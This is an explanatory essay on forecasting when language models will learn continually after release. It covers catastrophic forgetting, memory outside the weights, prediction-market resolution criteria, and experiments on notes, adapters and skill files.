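# Forecasting when language models will keep learning after release

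## What would it mean for a language model to keep learning?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies build chatbots and office assistants on such models, and most of what these products can do comes from training that ended before release. Continual learning is learning that goes on during use, persists between sessions and does not destroy earlier abilities. People naturally learn this way. Artificial neural networks, which include language models, almost entirely lack the ability, according to the textbook chapter *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). Forecasting continual learning means estimating how likely language models are to gain it, by what date and in which technical form.

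### Training and release

A model consists mainly of weights, often billions of numbers that set how strongly each unit in a network influences the others. The weights start out random. During training, the developer feeds the network vast amounts of text, measures how wrong its predictions are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Further rounds of training shape how the model answers questions and what it refuses. All of this happens before release, and the weights stay fixed afterwards. A user who praises a good answer does not change them, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, a Transformer article for general readers.

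To bring a model up to date, the developer has to train it again. Training on the new material alone does not work, and van de Ven and colleagues say that training on old and new data together often gives disappointing results. Companies therefore tend to retrain the whole network from scratch periodically, despite the expense. Research groups are working on alternatives. In October 2026 Google Research described a method that moves what a model has learned in use into its weights during scheduled offline phases. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* points out that this will end the fixed cutoff in Google's models only if the design ships.

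### What a model picks up in one conversation

A model with fixed weights can still adapt to what is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. This includes the user's messages, attached documents and the model's own earlier replies. If a user pastes in five customer complaints with a category for each, the model will usually categorise a sixth in the same way. Adapting to the context without any change to the weights is called in-context learning.

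The effect ends with the conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the context window to working memory in its developer documentation and explains that each new turn includes the whole earlier exchange. The model computes a reply from that text and keeps nothing. Jeong (2026), in *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs*, calls such models stateless because they discard their internal representation of the text after every pass. A new conversation starts with an empty window, so the user has to explain the complaint categories again.

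Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* describes two common ways product designers work around this. The first is compaction, in which the application asks the model to summarize a conversation that is nearing the limit (up to a million tokens, or word pieces, in the company's flagship models, roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*). The summary replaces the original text and may omit details. The second is to have the model write notes to a file and to insert those notes at the start of later conversations. The notes are a form of external memory, a term that also covers databases and other stores that a model reads and writes while its weights stay fixed.

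### Catastrophic forgetting

A more direct remedy would be to train the released model a little further each night on the day's conversations. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on new material.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this forgetting on a small scale in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They trained a language model with two million weights, tiny by current standards, to add three-digit numbers (task A). Then they trained it to reverse the order of digits (task B), without any more addition problems. As it learned to reverse digits, its accuracy at addition collapsed. They went on to train it on sorting and a second kind of addition, and with each new task the model lost its ability to do the earlier ones.

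Both tasks use the same weights. In the second round, training measures errors only on task B, so it will change any weight if doing so helps with B, even if A depends on that weight. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) gives this as the cause of forgetting. Experiments in 1989 and 1990 showed that the effects of these many small changes on older tasks do not mostly cancel out, although some researchers in the 1980s had hoped they would.

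A network that forgets an old task while learning a new one usually has enough capacity for both. Van de Ven and colleagues note that the same network can learn both tasks if the trainer mixes examples of the two. Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the model before each new task, used the copy to generate old problems, and added these to the new training data, which eliminated the forgetting. But when they trained a six-million-weight model on 100 billion tokens, it had so little spare capacity left that it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

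A trainer can prevent a model from forgetting by leaving its weights unchanged, but then the model learns nothing new. Researchers call this tension the stability–plasticity dilemma. As a compromise, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. In a replication, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a sequence of tasks, each using images of handwritten digits altered in a different way. The penalty preserved accuracy on the first task better than training without it, but sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on later tasks.

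How much of their existing abilities larger models lose in further training depends a good deal on the choices of whoever trains them. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) lowered scores for general abilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. One model acknowledged 99.6% of questions unrelated to food before it was fine-tuned on nutrition, and 10.7% afterward. But *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) found that gentler settings can avoid most of the damage. When a seven-billion-weight model was trained to use software tools, taking smaller training steps on smaller batches lowered its score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more of its old abilities.

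Some of the lost performance can also be recovered without retraining the whole network. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, trained models on a sequence of sentence-sorting tasks, then retrained only the output layer. For plain sequential training, this closed about three quarters of the gap to a model trained on all the tasks together. A forecaster who treats catastrophic forgetting as a fixed barrier is therefore assuming too much, although these experiments used shorter and tidier sequences of tasks than real work involves.

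### One assistant, six months

Suppose a software company uses an AI assistant every working day from January to the end of June. In the first week, the lead engineer tells it to change only the code she has asked about. Later it comes across facts, such as where the billing system keeps its records. It could also develop a sense of which changes tend to break things, which is harder to write down. The system could store these lessons in four places.

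| Place | What the assistant has in June | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Whatever the current conversation contains | A new session starts empty |
| External memory | Notes from January, which it reads when they seem relevant | A lesson that nobody wrote down, or that a search misses, has no effect |
| Adapter (a small set of extra weights on top of the fixed model) | Habits and facts that need no reading | Limited room; each update takes a training run |
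| Full weights | The same, with room for larger skills | Risk to everything the model could do before |

The context window fills sooner than its size suggests. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) generated realistic software-development conversations of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens each. At one such conversation a day, a million-token window would fill in about three and a half working weeks, and the conversations would then have to be compacted. With the whole original conversation in context, their model answered 90.1% of questions about it correctly. It answered 43.2% correctly after one round of summary and new work, and 36.8% after three rounds. They also trained a LoRA, a common type of adapter, on facts from the same conversations. With an empty context window, the model answered 80.4% of questions correctly with the adapter and 11.8% without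 it.

That is a large difference, but the test favors the adapter. The adapter's training data had the same short question-and-answer format as the test, and the adapter was compared with a summary of a summary, whereas a real company would probably also keep searchable notes. Most of the questions (808 of 1,146) were about project facts, so the result is better evidence about learning the billing records than about learning the feel for what breaks.

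The lead engineer can read, correct or delete a note, which she cannot do with a weight, and a recall score does not measure these advantages. But every note takes up space in the context window whenever the model uses it. An adapter takes up no space there and is small, about the size of a short phone video according to Transformer, so a provider could plausibly keep one for each customer. The same article likens LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work well for amending recipes, though it would take an absurd number of them to make a motorcycle repair manual. Changing the full weights offers the most scope, but the provider would then have to maintain a separate copy of the whole model for this company or let the company's lessons reach every other customer.

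The assistant does not need to keep everything it learns, wherever it stores it. Kumar et al. (2025) argue in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that forgetting information is not catastrophic if that information never comes up again. For example, if the company cancelled a project in February, the assistant can forget the details by June.

### Why the date matters

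Much of an experienced employee's value comes from what they have learned on the job. An assistant that starts each day without that knowledge can take over some tasks, but is a poor substitute for a colleague who has been there six months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has called the absence of continual learning a "huge huge problem" for this reason, and the publication Transformer suggests that a model that learns continually, if widely used, could greatly speed up changes in the labour market. Others think continual learning matters less. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that making existing systems bigger will produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects language models to transform the economy even if they never learn continually. If Lambert is right, it may be hard to say afterwards when continual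 learning arrived.

The other reason is that safety measures rely on a model staying the same after release. A released model accumulates benchmark results, reports from red teams (testers who try to provoke harmful behaviour) and sometimes an outside body's approval. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that all of these apply to one particular set of weights, and treats the loss of certification as the main constraint on learning after release, ahead of the cost of computing. Once the weights change, the test reports describe a model that is no longer in use. Malicious users could also teach a model bad behaviour if it updated itself on every piece of feedback. External memory can make test results less reliable too, though less visibly, because six months of notes can change what an assistant does while its weights still match the tested version exactly. Developers and regulators who want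 to replace one-off testing with repeated checks would like to know how long they have to make the change.

### The vocabulary of forecasts

The few technical terms used in these forecasts are easiest to learn from an example with invented numbers. The event is "a company sells an assistant that learns continually", leaving its exact wording aside, and there are 100 equally likely futures as seen from the end of 2026.

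| Year | Futures in which the event happens that year | Cumulative probability by year's end | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20 | 20% | 20 of 100 = 20% |
| 2028 | 20 | 40% | 20 of 80 = 25% |
| 2029 | 15 | 55% | 15 of 60 = 25% |
| 2030 | 9 | 64% | 9 of 45 = 20% |
| Later or never | 36 | | |

The third column is the cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the event has happened by each date. This probability can only rise or stay level over time. The median is the date at which it reaches 50%. Here that date falls in 2029, around the end of August if arrivals are spread evenly over the year. A median of 2029 is a much weaker claim than "it will happen in 2029", which is true in only 15 of the 100 futures. A forecaster who thinks the event has less than a 50% chance of ever happening has no median date.

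The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Writing F(t) for the cumulative probability at the end of year t, the hazard rate for that year is

h(t) = [F(t) − F(t−1)] / [1 − F(t−1)].

The number of futures in the second column drops from 20 in 2028 to 15 in 2029, even though the hazard rate stays at 25%, because there are fewer futures left in which the event hasn't happened yet. The hazard rates can also be converted back into a cumulative probability. Multiplying the yearly chances of *no* event gives a 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.36 chance that the event hasn't happened by the end of 2030, and so a 64% chance that it has.

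A hazard rate is one kind of conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. A forecast can also be conditional on a separate event. Suppose the forecaster gives a 30% chance that some laboratory publishes a decisive new training method in 2027, and thinks the assistant will be on sale by the end of 2028 with probability 75% if that happens and 25% if it does not. The overall probability is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.40, the figure in the table. If the method does appear, the forecast for 2028 should rise from 40% to 75%, which would not mean the earlier forecast was a mistake.

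Adding a condition can also change the median. In the 64 futures where the event happens by the end of 2030, the median falls in 2028, a year earlier than in all 100.

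## What event is being forecast?

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, Transformer reported. The year is nearly over, but his wording leaves it unclear whether he was right. Companies already sell assistants that keep notes on their users. If those count, the prediction was safe when he made it. If the model has to learn a job the way a new employee would, no product on sale is known to qualify.

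The same ambiguity affects the argument about dates. *What is continual learning...?* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, observes that many people who expect a solution within one to three years think in-context learning could provide it, while people with longer timelines often argue that it is not enough. The two groups disagree partly about how far in-context learning can go and partly about what counts as continual learning. Because of the second disagreement, two forecasters could expect exactly the same products to be on sale in 2029 and still give different dates for continual learning.

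### Any lasting update, or only changed weights

The LessWrong post, part of a sequence on continual learning and safety, has the broadest definition in use. It defines a continual learner as an agent (a language model set up to carry out tasks) that "undergoes persistent updates during deployment". The updates can be to the agent's weights, context window, memory banks, tools or scaffold (the ordinary program that decides when to call the model and with what text). Continual learning has already arrived by this definition, since the instruction files that coding assistants read at the start of each session are enough to qualify.

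The paper therefore adds a graded term. An agent is an *effective* continual learner to the extent that it updates constantly, learns useful things efficiently, and does not catastrophically forget what it could do before. Persistence also comes in degrees. A lesson only has to last as long as it is useful, so a context window big enough for a task of several months would do, even if the provider wiped it afterwards. Notes that a person writes for the agent can count too, but the paper describes them as less effective because human effort is slow and scarce. One reader objected to the condition about forgetting, arguing that people's skills also get rusty.

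This is a sensible way to describe systems, but it is hard to forecast with because existing products already pass the yes-or-no test and the graded test has no pass mark. The paper acknowledges that there was no time to turn its definition into precise milestones and expresses the hope that somebody else will do so.

Others require the model's weights to change. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, defines continual learning as "the model's weights getting updated from deployment". Transformer takes the same view and compares a chatbot with stored notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. Academic usage is mostly similar. According to *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026), the field has historically concentrated on updating a single model's parameters,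 although the paper itself proposes combining this with in-context learning. Some researchers have set stricter requirements, and a NeurIPS workshop description, *Continual Learning*, includes a bounded system size and no direct access to past experience among them. A folder of notes that grows every week would violate the size limit, and saved transcripts would give the system direct access to past experience.

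Patel argues that the mechanism matters because a store that keeps growing with every user and every lesson does not scale, and because people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it to new cases. He is answering an objection he raises himself, that if employees take six months to become productive, and six months of work fits into the context window, nobody needs to change the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also describes memory systems outside the weights as leaving the model frozen, but considers the possibility that they are enough for any practical purpose, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

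That dispute is about which method will work. A forecaster who defines the event as requiring changed weights has already taken a side, and may assign a low probability to something customers would say they already have.

A third approach is to test what the system can do, however it is built. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes long-term memory storage among ten abilities of a well-educated adult, and defines it as the ability to "stably acquire, consolidate, and store new information from recent experiences". Its components include applying a user's rules and corrections consistently and unprompted over time, and carrying out a learned procedure when someone mentions its name. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* similarly counts weight updates, retrieval, stored memory, long contexts and mixtures of these as continual learning systems,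 but evaluates whether a system has absorbed what it was given. For instance, the system should drop outdated beliefs and bring up a fact that is relevant only by implication. An assistant that can say where the billing records are, but does not mention them when invoices go missing, would do badly.

### The wording of a prediction market

Few forecasts of continual learning come with resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event has happened. One that does is Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* Manifold is a site where people bet play money on questions that other users write, and LMArena ranks models by the votes of people who compare their answers. As the question stood in May 2026, it would resolve YES if all of the following held before 1 January 2028:

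1. A model ranks in LMArena's top ten at any point while a publicly available version of it offers the capability.
2. End users can get at the feature, directly or through a programming interface. A research demo is not enough.
3. The system encodes new information in learned parameters, and does not merely insert it into the context.
4. The weights update automatically during or after user sessions. Training jobs that someone starts by hand do not count, and neither does a slower schedule such as weekly batches.
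5. Learning accumulates. Training a fresh adapter from scratch each session does not count.

Samuel Knoche, who wrote the question, also meant to exclude retrieving documents into the prompt, long context windows, and storing past exchanges as text. He meant to include adapters that update between sessions, small memory modules that adjust their own parameters as they process input, and test-time training, in which some layers of the model keep learning while it produces an answer.

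The version that Manifold displayed in December 2025 had only three conditions. In late January, Knoche discovered that Google lets customers train a LoRA adapter on its Gemini 2.5 models. This service is public and changes parameters between sessions, so a trader could have argued that the event had already happened. Knoche did not think it should count, but he was unsure where to draw the line, for example if Google added a feature that trained a new adapter every day on a user's recent conversations. One trader answered that the adapter should learn from the sessions themselves, in the background. Another said that "online learning" implied something automatic rather than a fine-tuning service. Knoche then added the fourth and fifth conditions.

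He also changed the first condition, which had required a top-ten rank "while offering this capability". A trader had pointed out that nobody can talk to a customer's adapted Gemini on LMArena. Under the new wording, the ranked model and the version that learns can be different. The revision made the conditions harder to meet in two respects and easier in one, so the market's prices before and after January are forecasts of slightly different events.

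Some cases are still unclear. Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates the weights of its Composer model using data from customers' coding sessions, as often as every five hours according to the LessWrong post. This could count as updating "after user sessions" or as a slower schedule, and so could an automatic nightly run. The LessWrong post can treat the frequency of updates as a matter of degree, but a market needs a cutoff. Knoche's list of things that count also conflicts with his fifth condition. The list includes test-time training, but a model that learns this way during one conversation and resets its layers before the next accumulates nothing.

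None of the five conditions concerns quality, which is a larger gap. The question could resolve YES even if the version that learns retained a user's name but lost the ability to do long division.

Knoche also wrote a companion question on Manifold, *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?* In March 2026 its text gave the deadline as "before January 1, 2028", the same as the other question's, so taken literally the two questions were identical. The closing date on the companion's page, however, was 31 December. Its three traders seem to have gone by the title, since they gave it a much lower probability than the other question. Anyone who collects forecasts by title alone will miss the discrepancy.

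Two other markets use the words "continual learning" for different events. Manifold's *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* requires a result that makes general language models better at learning *from context*, which Knoche's question excludes. The result must be a conceptual advance, not an improvement from scaling alone. A paper is not enough, because publicly accessible models must use the method and there must be wide agreement that it is legitimate. A new design that let a model use a year of text without losing track could resolve this question YES and Knoche's NO. An adapter that was reliably updated every night using known methods could resolve Knoche's YES and this one NO.

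The other is an entry called "A significant advance in continual learning" in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* Its creator explained in December 2025 that the model should remember facts or skills over a long period "like a human", and should not make the egregious memory errors common among the bots in the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents work on shared projects. When someone offered a benchmark as evidence, a trader complained that higher rewards and lower costs were better, but it was unclear how high or low they had to be to show that continual learning had been achieved. The creator has said that he will settle ambiguous cases by his best judgement, so traders are partly forecasting how he will decide.

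A usable criterion that addresses the trader's complaint could require, for example, that after 60 working days with one customer, an assistant completes 80% of new tasks of a kind it failed on the first day, and that its score on a fixed set of unrelated tests falls by no more than two points. These numbers are arbitrary, but two people who otherwise disagree could run the test and agree on the result.

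### A ladder of events

Even with the mechanism settled, "when will it arrive?" has several answers, because a technology arrives in stages. For learning through weight updates, a ladder of events might look like this:

- **Research prototype.** A team demonstrates a model that learns from months of real use and keeps its earlier abilities, and outsiders confirm the result.
- **Public feature.** A company offers a system that meets this standard to ordinary customers.
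- **Widespread use.** At least ten million people use such a feature every week.
- **As good as an employee.** A feature in widespread use learns an office job as well as a typical new recruit does in the same time.

The table gives one forecaster's probabilities, again with invented numbers.

| Event has happened by the end of | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research prototype | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
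| Public feature | 30% | 56% | 75% | 85% |
| Widespread use | 8% | 28% | 54% | 70% |
| As good as an employee | 2% | 7% | 20% | 35% |

Each row is a cumulative distribution. The numbers can only fall or stay level down each column, because each event requires the one before it. Customers can't buy the feature unless the capability exists, but the capability could exist without anyone selling it. If B cannot happen without A, then P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and the last factor is at most 1. For 2029, the forecaster puts the prototype at 80%, a public feature at 70% if there is a prototype, widespread use at 50% if there is a feature, and employee-level learning at 25% if use is widespread. Multiplying these gives 56% for a public feature, 28% for widespread use, and 7% for employee-level learning.

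This person's median forecast is 2027 for the prototype, 2029 for the feature and 2031 for widespread use. For employee-level learning, the median is after 2033, if there is one. These forecasts are consistent with each other because they are about different events, but four headlines quoting one date each would look like a disagreement among four experts.

The rule holds only if each stage keeps the requirements of the earlier ones. Composer is a public product whose weights change with use, so on a loose reading it has reached the second stage. But according to the LessWrong post, no known system turns records of use into good training examples, and avoids damaging general abilities, well enough to count as effective continual learning. On that view, Composer has not passed the first stage. A forecaster who thinks a public feature is more likely than a prototype may be applying a lower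 standard to the feature.

A laboratory could build an employee-level learner and keep it for its own staff, so the ability could exist before anything like it is in widespread use. To forecast when the ability first exists, a forecaster should remove "in widespread use" from the definition of the last stage. The probability of that event must stay below the prototype's, but it could be higher or lower than the probability of widespread use.

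Removing the requirement to change the weights could raise the figures but not lower them, since any system that meets the stricter wording also meets the looser one. It might raise the figures for the first three stages a great deal.

### Working in the laboratory, on sale to the public

The step from prototype to public feature needs its own estimate because the obstacles are different. For example, Google researchers developed a method for moving new information into a model's weights during offline "sleep" phases. They tested it on open Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion weights, far smaller than Google's flagship, and the new facts came from documents, not user conversations. Search Engine Journal notes that they did not report what a sleep cycle costs, that nobody outside the team has replicated the results, and that Google has made no statement about deployment. The article also proposes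 a test: if no Google model announcement within roughly 18 months mentions periodic updates between releases or something similar, the method will have remained a research direction. That puts the deadline around April 2028.

A company might also hold back a method that works. Gabe Goodhart, an engineer at IBM, points out in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that people trust current AI because its weights are static, so what worked yesterday should work today. A model that kept learning could behave differently for different users, which he expects to cause security and consistency problems. These problems give a bank's supplier more reason to delay a release than they give a start-up selling a hobby app.

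In the meantime the company could use the system internally. The LessWrong definition covers internal deployment, while Knoche's question requires access for end users, so the same system could satisfy the first for a year or more before it counted toward the second. Outsiders might not hear of it until later, so anyone forecasting when the capability will *exist* has to specify whether they mean the date it is achieved or the date the public learns of it.

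### One product under each definition

Imagine an assistant that has fixed weights but keeps notes. After every session it writes down what it learned and corrects old entries, and it nearly always finds the right note later. After six months at a software company, it follows the lead engineer's rule about changing only the code she asked about, with no reminders, and it can run the release procedure when someone asks for it by name. Millions of people use the assistant, and its model ranks in LMArena's top ten. Leaving deadlines aside, would a forecast of continual learning have come true?

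| Definition or question | Verdict | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong post, continual learner | Yes | The notes are a lasting update |
| LessWrong post, effective continual learner | To a large extent | There is no pass mark |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, memory storage | Probably much of it | It applies rules and procedures unprompted |
| *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* | Depends on the test | Notes must surface when only implicitly relevant |
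| Patel | No | The weights have not changed |
| NeurIPS workshop list | No | The store grows, and the past stays readable |
| Manifold, weight-based online learning | No | It fails the third condition |
| Manifold, major breakthrough | Doubtful | Better note-keeping may not be "conceptual" |
| Manifold, significant advance | Probably yes | The creator decides what is "like a human" |

The verdict on memory storage is less certain than it seems. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test underlying abilities rather than rely only on tasks that a system could solve through "compensatory strategies". A strict examiner might count a notebook as one of these strategies, as a strict examiner of human memory certainly would.

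Now suppose the provider also trains a small adapter automatically after each session, using the day's notes and building on the previous day's version. Knoche's question would resolve YES, even if no customer could tell the difference or the assistant got slightly worse. An employer deciding whether to hire a trainee next spring has little use for that answer and would do better to forecast performance. The adapter is what matters to a regulator whose approval covers one particular set of weights.

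## How far can memory outside the weights go?

The imaginary assistant in the last example nearly always retrieved the right note. Real assistants are less reliable, and may retrieve a note that is out of date, or accurate but no help with the task. Whether external memory is enough depends on how often these failures happen and how much of an experienced employee's knowledge anyone can write down.

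### The life of a note

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe the process in detail for Spark, a memory service sold by their employer. Suppose the software company's assistant botches a release by not changing the version number.

1. After the task, the assistant learns that the release failed and writes one rule: when preparing a release, update the version file first. Spark saves nothing during the task itself, so a confident mistake made halfway through doesn't become a rule.
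2. Spark stores the rule with a title and a question that a future assistant might ask, such as "What do I do before a release?" Filters reject malicious or worthless entries and merge duplicates.
3. Before the next release, the assistant searches the store. Spark ranks the matches by relevance and by how useful earlier users found them, and the text of the best ones goes into the context window.
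4. Background programs delete old rules, reconcile conflicting ones and derive general rules from groups of similar ones.

The model works exactly as it did before, but it now has different text to read. *Memento-Skills* expresses this as a formula, slightly simplified here:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c), summed over all entries c in the memory M.

The left side is the probability that the whole system takes action a in situation s. On the right, μ is the probability that the search picks entry c, and p is the probability that the fixed model takes action a after reading it. *Memento-Skills* (2026) keeps p fixed and improves the system by changing M. As an invented example, suppose the assistant gets a release right 90% of the time with the right note and 30% of the time with a wrong one. If the search finds the right note 80% of the time, the assistant succeeds 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2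 × 0.3 = 78% of the time. If the store grows and the search finds the right note only half the time, success drops to 60%, even though every note is as good as before.

Systems differ in what they store. A skill file contains instructions for a procedure, sometimes with small programs attached. A retrieval database holds documents cut into passages, so replacing last year's price list changes the assistant's answers the same day. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, for example from "billing records" to "server A". Some graphs put dates on the links. If a company moves its billing records to another server in May, the system gives the old link an end date and adds a new one, so the assistant can say where the records are now and where they were in March. *Panini* (Rajesh, Holur and colleagues, 2026) uses a structured memory for new documents and changing facts, and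 describes learning through the weights as promising but delicate.

### The case that this is enough

The AI researcher Daniel Paleka suggests using a long context, putting all useful feedback into the coding assistant's instruction file, and turning any section that gets too long into a skill file. He sees no need for fine-tuning.

The policy writer Dean Ball came to a similar view in February 2026 after working with new coding agents. When he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project, it would search his earlier projects for similar problems. It might find that a tool had caused trouble two months before because of an easily missed step in preparing the data, and plan around it. A software engineer picks up this kind of knowledge over weeks or months, so Ball struggles to see why it shouldn't count as learning on the job.

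As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each piece of text and consults them when it produces the next piece. Samuel Hammond, an economist, argues that this store makes the model behave as if its weights had changed, and that in simple cases the effect resembles one small step of training. He and Zvi Mowshowitz also argue that notes are more practical because companies release a better model every few months. Notes can move to the new model, but a customer whose lessons are in the old weights has to train them in again or stay a model behind. Hammond says only that in-context learning is *almost* all you need, and he expects developers to try compressing a session into a small change to the weights.

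Letta's *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025) adds that a bad change to the notes is easy to undo. Letta sells software for agents with memory, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about moving notes between models has some experimental support. Tablan and colleagues gave Mistral Large, an open-weights model, rules that the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 had written while working on banking tasks. Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%. Sonnet's rate also rose, from 24.8% to 31.4%, when it was given Mistral's rules.

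In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, published on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert concedes that language model systems will not learn as humans do, but he still expects more context and more computing power to make them learn continually. The investment firm a16z, in an essay that argues for learning in the weights, grants that in-context learning "absolutely does work".

### Does experience improve later work?

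Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* by giving a nine-billion-weight model 109 tasks in four environments. They scored each task before the model could learn from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier, different tasks in the same environment. The memory was simply the model's successful past attempts and their results, kept in the context window until the space ran out. A third version of the agent also updated an adapter by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

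| Environment | No memory | Past attempts in context | Context and weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in one code repository | 13.4% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Managing files through a set of apps | 57.7% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Measuring things in a simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Repairing queries to a financial database | 28.5% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

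Weight updates alone reached 37.0%. Context could provide most of the benefit on these tasks, as Lambert and the others would predict. But each sequence had only 21 to 44 tasks, and six months of complete attempts would not fit into any current context window.

The gain on the database was also small. One possible reason, based on the records of the attempts, is that the model often skipped checks the new task needed when it had past attempts to go by. On the last task of one sequence, the model tested a query before submitting it in all 16 attempts without memory and in none of the 16 with memory. All 32 attempts failed. Updating the weights as well largely restored the checking.

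Tablan and colleagues tested a memory that stored written rules instead of raw attempts. Their agents tried each of 97 bank customer-service cases four times and could search about 700 policy documents, with or without memory. Mistral Large solved 6.4% of cases without memory, 10.3% when it wrote rules after being told only whether it had succeeded, and 17.0% when it was also shown the correct solution after each failure. With these corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 24.8% to 39.7%.

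The agents made these gains when they repeated the same cases, although the simulated customer's wording varied. In the first round, they had rules from most of the earlier cases by the time they reached the late ones, yet they did about as well as they did without memory. The researchers suspect that each case depends on its own rule. The result therefore suggests that memory helps with recurring situations, but gives little reason to think that the agents became better at banking in general. The experiment also ran each condition only once and used perfectly accurate feedback, which few employers could supply.

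### When the search finds the wrong note

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a library of skill files that contained the right skill for each task and others that did not belong to it. As the library grew from 5 skills to 100, the right skills fell from 29.6% to 3.3% of those the agents used, averaged over two agents. Yet the agents completed 39.3% of tasks with the large library and 36.4% with the small one.

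This result looks reassuring. The agents opened many skills, often including the right one, which partly explains it. Related skills could also help. But the skills may not have mattered much on these tasks, in which case the experiment gives little evidence about what happens when an assistant needs a particular note.

Finding the right note is harder when the others resemble it. When the other skills were similar to the right one, a standard search tool ranked it first in 70.5% of cases with 5 skills and 53.4% with 100. When they were dissimilar, the figures were 96.6% and 93.2%. After six months at one company, most of an assistant's notes will be about the same few systems, so it will have to search similar notes, probably more than 100 of them.

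An assistant can also overuse its stored notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that Kimi K2.5 always brings up a stored note about apples, whereas Claude ignores the note when it is irrelevant. The post describes this overuse as a weakness that newer models are overcoming.

### Notes that age, conflict or were wrong to begin with

A growing memory store tends to get worse unless something removes old entries. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how stale documents come to dominate search results while low-quality entries accumulate, and concludes that memory systems need ways to forget selectively. Letta calls the long-term result "memory rot" and attributes it mainly to how models write memories. It says models are excellent at using context but do not reliably produce notes that will help with future tasks.

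Rewriting notes also loses information. Dwarkesh Patel complained that Claude Code would undo a hard-won optimization after compaction because the summary left out the reason for it. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz suggests putting the reason in a comment next to the code, where the assistant will see it before making a change. That should often work, as long as someone recognizes at the time which reasons will matter later.

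Dates on notes resolve the simplest conflicts, such as those between notes written before and after the billing records moved in May. They help less if the lead engineer says in January to change only the code she asked about, and in April thanks the assistant for also fixing a bug in nearby code. The newer note might replace the older one or be an exception that applies only to obvious bugs, and a new colleague would probably ask her which.

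Notes can also be harmful from the start. Jiang and colleagues found that an agent with no skill file succeeded 59.4% of the time on one set of command-line tasks. Its success rate rose to 75.5% with a file made from five successful attempts, but fell to 51.6% with one made from five failures. In another test, with a different agent, the files came from three successes and two failures. The agent succeeded 74.6% of the time if the file's writer knew which attempts had succeeded, and 40.0% if not. An assistant whose users rarely tell it how its work turned out may therefore write notes that make it perform worse.

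### Skills that are hard to put into words

In his best-known objection, Patel compares teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next. He argues that nobody would learn to play by reading instructions, however good they became, and that users have no other way to teach a model. He also notes that a model can pick up his style partway through an essay, then lose it when the session ends.

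Mowshowitz thinks giving the model a collection of Patel's past edits would easily solve the second problem. In response to the saxophone example, he says that a model can read far more than a student, start again from the same state as often as necessary, and build tools. He is confident that, with enough work, he could write a program that operates a saxophone-playing robot.

Examples probably convey some things that rules miss, since Mirtaheri and colleagues got large gains from raw attempts. But when Jiang and colleagues gave agents lightly cleaned records of past work, the success rate fell to 55.9%, from 59.1% with no memory. Skill files distilled from the same records raised it to 61.9%. Running out of time accounted for 10.6% of cases with the records and 4.4% with skill files, so the format that preserves the most detail can also slow the agent down.

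The skill files helped by giving the agent a procedure to follow in 65.7% of cases, and mainly by supplying knowledge it lacked in only 4.5%. Failures in setting up the software environment fell from 5.3% of cases to 0.2%, while logic errors fell only from 8.3% to 7.4%. The agent misapplied or ignored the skill in a tenth of cases. A good checklist helps a person in much the same way, but most employers wouldn't consider it equivalent to six months' experience.

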